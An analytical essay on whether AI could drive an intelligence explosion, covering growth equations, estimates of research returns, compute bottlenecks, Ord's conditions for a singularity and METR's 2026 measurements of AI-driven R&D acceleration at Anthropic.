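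Most defenders of an intelligence explosion accept that ideas get harder to find. They reply that better AI also supplies more research labour, which may grow faster than the difficulty does. Jones's equation for the growth of ideas makes the comparison exact:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power. As before, L is research labour, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI can do everything a human AI researcher can. Research labour is then the computing power C that runs the AI researchers, multiplied by their efficiency:

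L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power is fixed, this is the general growth equation with an exponent p of 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate rises only if p is above 1, which requires λ > β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling takes less time.

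The table shows how many years it takes to reach a given number of doublings if the first doubling takes one year and λ is 1.

| Doublings of efficiency | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 5 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 20 | 164 |

Efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years when r is 1.25. With r at 0.8, it keeps rising forever, but the twentieth doubling alone takes 27 years. Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. Thorstad is right that this increasing difficulty can prevent an explosion, but evidence that ideas are getting harder to find isn't enough to show that it will.

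If r is below 1, research can still speed up greatly when AI first takes it over, but the speed-up fades. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier introduced in 1959. It saved time for researchers everywhere, including Xerox's own engineers, so it technically started a feedback loop in photocopier design, but the loop died out almost at once.

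Ord points out that this equation describes a growing supply of AI labour, in which the AI researchers become cheaper to run but no more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of a type of software's efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Ege Erdil and colleagues made an estimate from the history of computer chess in 2024, and Tom Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden made another in 2025. Daniel Eth and Davidson concluded from such estimates that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of research, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. *The software intelligence explosion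 debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) added figures for language models and computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collected these results.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
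| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The values for software are much higher than the value for the economy as a whole, where the β of about 3 that Bloom and his colleagues found implies an r of only about one third. AI research may therefore be one of the few fields where better tools could produce the next improvement without extra money or equipment.

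### Compute as a bottleneck

Thorstad also objects that one slow step is enough to hold back the whole loop. In AI research, the most likely such step is running experiments. A thousand times as many AI researchers could propose a thousand times as many training methods, but would have to test them on the same chips. Ho and Whitfill say experts disagree wildly about whether this would block an intelligence explosion.

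*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily a company can make up for scarce computing power with more research labour. The estimates range from not at all to quite easily, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If small experiments are informative, the bottleneck loosens as AI improves, because more efficient software lets researchers run them with less computing power, but it does not loosen if researchers have to test ideas at nearly full scale.

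MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant AI labour would also make each experiment more useful. When experiments are scarce, it is worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best ones and analysing the results. This would help only up to a point, because even a perfectly chosen experiment still has to be run.

### Three feedback loops

AI could also remove the bottleneck by helping produce more computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, each with its own delay.

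| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and manufacturers | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Mining materials, building factories and running them | Years to build a factory | 80% |

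The software loop will probably start first, because the work is done entirely on computers and AI companies already have the data they need to automate it. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and skills that engineers pass on in person. Chip production needs capable robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

The loops that take longest to start are also the most likely to accelerate. Historically, doubling all the inputs to chip research has led to about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys. This agrees with Bloom's figures for transistors, which give a β of 0.2 and therefore an r of 5. But those inputs included equipment as well as researchers, so AI labour alone would achieve less. In chip production, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, as long as materials last, and any improvement in their design raises the returns above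 1.

Even if the software loop is too weak to accelerate, it could still do so with help from the others. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and at 90% for all three loops. In one of their scenarios, a quick software explosion slows after a thousandfold gain, and the hardware loops take over later. In another, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and gradually accelerates until AI doubles in effective compute within months. (Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.)

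These percentages are rough judgements, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. But they weaken the common argument that there will be no explosion because r is below 1 for software. Even if r is below 1, that rules out only the fastest kind of explosion, which could happen within a single company before anyone builds a new factory.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could transform technology in general even without an accelerating feedback loop. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the research effort AI contributes grows 25-fold a year, because each year models become ten times as efficient and companies run them on 2.5 times as much computing power. This growth hardly affects the world's total research effort while AI does a small share of it. Once AI does as much research as people, the total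 grows almost as fast as AI's contribution.

They then use Jones's equation to work out how much research it would take to make a century of progress in ten years. They use whole-economy values of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β.

1. To make technology improve ten times as fast, research effort has to jump 21.5-fold, because some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work.
2. To keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade.
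3. Together, these steps require about 620 times as much research effort as today.

Doubling research effort every year would be roughly enough. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, companies can no longer train larger models and the software loop doesn't accelerate, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. After ten years it has grown ten-million-fold, which corresponds to more than 300 years of progress under the equation.

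The large margin is reassuring only if the equation remains accurate at such extremes. The equation counts only thinking as an input to research, but many fields also need laboratories, materials and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI researchers could reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also describe overall progress as an average across fields, so rapid gains in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine. Jones and Tonetti's work on weak links suggests instead that if people need both better software and better medicine, the slower field limits overall progress more than an average implies.

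A calculation that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell shows how much the predicted speedup depends on the equation relating research effort to growth. Suppose extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel, so technology's growth rate rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times as much effort would then raise growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%. This is 13 times as fast, just enough for a century of progress in a decade, but the calculation assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for such a speedup is no longer clear if growth depends on effort in this way.

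### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation behind r, AI improves continuously, and each tiny improvement immediately speeds up research. In reality, a company has to train each new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord shows that this delay determines whether capability can become infinite in a finite time.

He starts with the continuous case, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. Growth is faster than every exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without bound. Reaching infinity in finite time takes more than that. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so all these times together have to add up to something finite:

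∫ dA/f(A) < ∞, from the starting level to infinity

If f(A) is A², the integral is finite and growth ends in a singularity. If f(A) is A log A, the integral is infinite, so A stays finite at every date, though it still grows as a double exponential, the curve Kurzweil expected. In Ord's example of how the second case could arise, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Total progress is then proportional to A log A.

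Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite is a narrow exception in continuous models, but the normal case when improvement comes in steps. In continuous models, raising the logarithm in the growth equation to the power 1.01 brings back the singularity, and even a little duplicated effort could slow growth to below exponential.

Let T_n be the generation time of the nth trip round the loop, and let ΔA_n be the capability that this trip adds. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

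- the generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability never passes that total. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish before a fixed date, and capability passes every level by then.

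Both conditions must hold, no matter how strongly one of them is met. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies capability A by 2^A. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01, the times add up to about 101 units, after which capability is infinite even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to it.

A loop with a minimum generation time therefore cannot produce a singularity, but the difference may not matter much in practice. In continuous time, if f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each trip around the loop takes a fixed time and adds A², the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10 trillion. Capability is still finite after six trips, but it would probably have reached some physical limit by then.

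Rising growth rates are also weaker evidence of a singularity than they seem. Suppose AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In many economic models, this would be the beginning of a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would grow about 310-fold in the first year and 80-million-fold in two years without ever becoming infinite.

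Estimates of r have the same problem, because whether growth ends in a singularity depends on how f behaves at every level of A, including levels that no AI has reached. An estimate above 1 over the past few years is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against, but neither is conclusive. Ord suggests also tracking how r changes and how far generation times could fall, and he thinks governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

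### What the result owes to the measure

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

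The usual reply to Thorstad's chess and Go examples is that Elo ratings are logarithmic. Ord adds that choosing to measure a quantity or its logarithm affects whether growth looks faster than exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity. If A becomes infinite at some date, so does log A. Thorstad's examples are therefore a weak objection to the mathematics of a singularity, but a better one to the claim that a thousandfold gain in computing or efficiency would give AI a thousand times the power to achieve things.

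Some measures could become infinite without AI becoming superhuman in general. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. An AI company with unlimited effective compute might solve all such problems and still produce a model with poor judgement about questions without checkable answers.

### The likely phases of an explosion

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines may take decades, and improving the way companies train models takes months. AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects it to tools and organises its work, in seconds. But if the model itself stays the same, it soon runs out of useful changes. Ord therefore expects an explosion to pass through several phases:

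1. People do nearly all the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the loop, so the growth rate rises.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens into an S.

Suppose that the first trip round the loop takes six months, each trip takes 20% less time than the one before, and every trip doubles capability. With no minimum trip time, infinitely many trips would fit into 30 months. If a trip must take at least a month, capability reaches 256 times its starting level after 25 months and about 8,000 times after 30. It then keeps doubling every month, six times as fast as at the start, until it nears the ceiling.

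This sequence again assumes the proportionality thesis, that each round of improvement multiplies capability by the same amount. If ideas become harder to find faster than AI improves, the second phase ends before generation times reach their minimum.

### The economic models of 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a network in which each part affects others. An elasticity measures the strength of each link. If a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, the elasticity of that link is 0.5. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

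For example, suppose a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and a 1% increase in research output improves AI by 1.2%. The product is 0.6, so an initial 1% gain in AI leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. The feedback adds to the original improvement, but the additions shrink toward zero. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last.

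By a rough calculation, Cunningham and his colleagues find that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. Their model also separates narrow from broad capabilities, because AI might get much better at the tests AI developers use without getting much better at other valuable work. An explosion in narrow capability could therefore leave most of the economy unchanged. METR, where Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill work, studies these loops to find out whether AI capabilities will grow faster than past trends suggest (METR 2026).

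Tadepalli objects to measuring research labour as a single quantity. He argues that if only the total mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI has to improve in both capability, which is the share of AI research tasks it can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

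In the model, an explosion with fixed computing power and staff requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. The tasks that still need people hold everything back if only efficiency improves, while gains in capability alone leave a fixed amount of computing power to cover more and more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research effort, and both returns must be above 1 for an explosion to happen.

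Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns from two growth rates. Each year, AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient, and the research staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first number by the logarithm of the second gives 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

To estimate the capability returns, he uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of the tasks in its tests. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This gives returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that AI research consists of tasks like METR's, which are mostly self-contained software problems, but research also includes different kinds of work, such as choosing a research direction over several months.

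Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges come from scattered, noisy data. His firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its returns were lower in 80% of the combinations.

Tadepalli's conclusion seems more favourable to an explosion than that of Cunningham and his colleagues, but the two address different questions. Cunningham and his colleagues ask whether the loops are strong enough now, while people still do much of the research. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate as AI took over more of the research. Both could be right if the loops are too weak today but growing stronger. Tadepalli's equations produce a singularity whenever both returns stay above 1, because improvement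 in them is continuous. Ord showed that with a minimum generation time, the same returns would give very fast but finite growth.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. They found that AI progress has sped up but that each further unit of progress has required more research spending. Their model of recursive self-improvement led them to conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. As with Thorstad's objection, the result depends on how much harder ideas become to find.

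Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how fast AI software is becoming more efficient. In Tadepalli's model, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than knowing all the other inputs together. One estimate, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, is a 3.2-fold gain each year. Another, which leaves out improvements that work only at large scale, is about 9%. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the efficiency returns would be 1.36 under the first estimate and 0.1 under the second.

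The other open question is what counts as research effort. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 counts only staff, although computing power for experiments was also growing. If staff and experiments contribute equally to progress, and computing power for experiments grows 4.5-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse give for the largest training runs, then research effort grows 3.3-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the efficiency returns fall to about 0.8. If better software doesn't reduce the computing power that experiments need, the returns fall to about 0.4, because only half of the research effort would benefit from the better software.

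## 2019 to 2026: Measurements of whether AI speeds up research

By 2026 researchers had enough data to start checking the models of self-improving AI against actual progress. Their measurements bear on three separate claims: that AI capability is growing faster than it used to, that AI itself is the cause, and that AI speeds up discovery in other fields. None of these guarantees the next, since more staff or a new training method could make AI improve faster without AI contributing, and AI could transform AI research without shortening drug trials.

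### The length of tasks

METR's record of time horizons begins with GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could barely write a coherent paragraph. No single test suits both that model and one that writes complex programs, so METR combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One set has 66 fragments of software work that each take a professional 1 to 30 seconds. In another, experts get eight hours to make progress on a hard problem. METR ranks all the tasks by how long skilled people take, then fits a curve to find each AI system's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

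| System | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, a 3.3-fold rise each year. It noted that the pace might have increased in 2024, but it had only six data points for that period. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the trend looked much faster after METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The revised doubling time was 131 days for systems since 2023, a 7-fold rise each year, and 89 days for those since 2024, a 17-fold rise. Moving the starting point by one year therefore more than doubles the estimated annual growth.

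METR has too few tasks long enough to test the newest systems, so it considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. Joel Becker of METR said in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* that the organization was "increasingly nervous" about the measurements it was publishing. The time horizons show faster growth after 2024, but they can't show whether growth sped up again during 2026.

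### A steadier index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. By Epoch's rule of thumb, a five-point gain corresponds to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. A steady yearly gain in points therefore means exponential growth in task length, and growth accelerates in the strong sense only if the yearly gain keeps rising.

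Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also found that METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024 than before. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems step by step. In a separate analysis of four measures, Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, fitted these three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate.

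The two straight lines mean that progress sped up once and then held a steady pace. Epoch measured a gain of about 15 points a year after April 2024, a pace at which task length doubles every four months. Later scores show a similar pace. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year.

The timing suggests that the cause was a new training method, which is how one S-curve takes over from another. This could have happened without AI helping to invent the method.

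The combined revenue of AI companies is misleading evidence of acceleration, though it seems clearer than other evidence, because the total can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and early figures for 2026 implied 8-fold growth over the year. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so the total sped up as Anthropic made up more of it. If one company earns 80 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns 20 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third.

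### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Indexes of this kind depend mostly on models that companies have released. But a company may use a better model internally for months before releasing it, and feedback would appear there first. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of such internal progress. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees studied Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

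The data included scores for three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. METR placed models on its timeline by when most Anthropic employees could use them. It neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's test results.

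Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, called the AECI. METR fitted one line to the scores before October 2025 and another to those after, and in its main analysis the second line rose 1.9 times as fast. In one year, Anthropic's models gained about as much on benchmarks as they had between October 2023 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
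|---|---|
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis, with three unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. An index has to assume how task difficulty is distributed in order to compare a gain from 60% to 70% on one test with a gain from 30% to 40% on another. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when that assumption was changed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

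The three newer, unreleased models kept to the steeper line, which suggests a lasting change rather than a single jump. With public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate, according to the newsletter thezvi. The unreleased models also explain why METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

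The lower figure for all developers is the main reason for caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two explanations for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the early scores made earlier progress look slower than it was, the acceleration would look much larger than it was. For example, a rise of 19 points a year is 1.9 times an earlier rate of 10, but only 1.4 times an earlier rate of 13.6.

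METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look too large. But some growth rates seemed to have risen further very recently, and the index has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

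### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Computing power is the most obvious rival explanation. Anthropic was using much more of it, but METR was confident that the amount used for training had not started to grow faster, so it couldn't explain why progress had sped up. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher there thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

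METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI caused 0.72 of that 0.9 increase. Without AI, the rate would have been about 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. If the rate rose to 1.4, the figure for all developers, the same 80% share would mean AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

METR's interviews suggest how AI might produce such an effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they could try far more. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant that could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though they saw early signs that it might soon do so.

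In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had estimated about 6 times for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. Even if the estimate of 12 were accurate, the company as a whole might work only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest took as long as before, all of the work together would take about half the time. To speed it up much further, AI would have to take over more of the remaining work.

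METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Readers have to take more on trust from METR than from a normal scientific paper, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In exchange for access, METR had given Anthropic the right to remove any confidential information from the published version. The cuts included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR could say where Anthropic had made important cuts, but not what they contained.

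Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. His defence is reasonable for a training method, but it's harder to see why it should cover every estimate of how much faster the work is going, since Anthropic publishes some of those estimates itself.

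METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague checked that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. However, its conclusion went against its expectation that a marked acceleration was unlikely, because research gets harder and progress depends heavily on computing power.

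In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic acknowledged that the speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. It judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

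The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic chose two years of progress in one as a threshold. By the time its AI speeds up research that much, the company plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Because these estimates are so uncertain, a company can't know exactly when it crosses such a threshold, and would have to prepare well before its best estimate reaches it.

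### When people misjudge their own speed

A METR experiment in early 2025 is a strong reason to distrust polls about productivity. Experienced software developers worked on real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR 2026), yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

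The tools improved quickly after that, and METR thinks developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than developers a year earlier, but it has only weak data on how much more. Its follow-up study paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably changed who took part. METR also couldn't reliably measure the time spent by developers who ran several AI agents at once. The raw results show some evidence of a speed-up, but METR cautions against reading much into them.

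If Anthropic's employees had made the same proportional error, their estimated 12-fold gain would really be about 8-fold, but nobody knows whether the error stays the same as the tools change. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. The survey had too few respondents and coarse answer options, and Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no. That survey supported the claim that AI was not yet close to automating research, and the later polls suggested enormous gains, but surveys are poor evidence for either conclusion.

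### What AI can do without help

OpenAI measured how often its models finished real research tasks inside the company, with and without human help. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and forecaster, analysed the figures in a guest essay for Noahpinion. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the seven-month average.

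Benchmarks suggest much longer times. By Epoch's rule of thumb, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the middle of the year, should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about four hours, 16 times as long. Naam concludes that real research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks imply.

The comparison isn't exact, as he admits, because the two sets contain different kinds of tasks. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have a clear goal, whereas a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week. But the risk of failure grows with the number of steps. If a four-hour project consisted of 16 short steps, each with an 86% chance of success, and any failure ruined the whole, the project would succeed only 9% of the time. An AI would do much better than this if it noticed and repaired its mistakes, but it could do worse if it missed them, because later steps would build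 on the error.

The lack of improvement in OpenAI's data is harder to interpret. Researchers tend to give a better assistant harder tasks, even among tasks that would take a person the same amount of time. The success rate could then stay flat while the models improved. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same tasks.

Anthropic's internal index shows much faster change. Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, always under human supervision. The share was above 90% when tasks on which Claude collaborated were included, but the index recorded no tasks that Claude completed autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the ratings could change because a model judged the work differently, even if the work itself had not changed.

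Benjamin Todd extrapolated the index and expected Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His dates depend on the shape of the curve. An S-curve through the figures for February and August passes 90% in early 2027, while a straight line passes it in late 2027. Neither extrapolation predicts when Claude could work without supervision, which is a separate category in the index and still had a share of zero.

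OpenAI's and Anthropic's results are compatible if AI takes part in almost all research but still needs frequent correction. People working with AI in this way can be much faster than people working alone, but their speed still depends partly on how quickly they can check the work.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Naam published his essay before METR's assessment. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself, but argued that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to become self-sustaining. He expected AI to do research autonomously at some point, but he also expected diminishing returns to prevent a runaway process unless someone made a major conceptual breakthrough. He conceded that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be underestimating it too.

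In the model by Cunningham and his colleagues, AI progress sustains itself if each 1% improvement in AI leads to at least another 1%. Naam's figure implies that a 1% improvement leads to only another 0.1% to 0.2%. That gain would lead to a smaller one, and so on, bringing the total improvement to between 1.11% and 1.25%.

METR's figures suggest stronger feedback. If AI makes progress 1.6 times as fast, and this feedback accounts for the whole speedup, each 1% improvement must lead to a further 0.38% improvement. The feedback would then have to be 2.6 times as strong to sustain itself. Using the figure for all developers, it would have to be 4.4 times as strong, which is close to the lower end of Naam's range.

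This conversion is rough. Some of the speed-up may be a one-time gain from handing routine work to AI, like the one Licklider hoped for in 1960, which would make the loop weaker than the calculation implies. The loop would be stronger if today's models have not yet had time to affect their successors. The calculation also relies on METR's guess of 80%, which outsiders can't check.

The assessment therefore casts more doubt on Naam's numbers than on his conclusion. It seriously challenges the view that feedback has had little effect so far, but a company can double its rate of progress and still be below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. Naam could also reply that METR's estimate relies largely on benchmarks, which he thinks exaggerate progress in real research.

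A simple extrapolation in the newsletter thezvi leads to a much more alarming conclusion, that fully automated self-improvement is less than a year away. It assumes that the growth rate will keep rising. METR found good evidence for one increase, which would also fit a single change from one straight line to a steeper one. If AI self-improvement is close to sustaining itself, the next few models should improve faster again, without a matching rise in the growth of staff or computing power. If the acceleration was mostly a one-time gain, the rate should level off or fall as research gets harder.

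### From more code to more discoveries

AI companies often cite the amount of code their employees produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' useful output, but others at METR disagreed.

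In one standard economic model, an eightfold increase in code multiplies a researcher's output by 8^s, where s is the share of the work spent coding. Output doubles if coding is a third of the work and rises 2.8-fold if it is half. Kwa assumes that a line of AI-assisted code is as useful and as concise as a line of older code. If the new code were twice as long for the same function, the real increase in code would be fourfold, and output would rise only 1.6-fold with coding as a third of the work.

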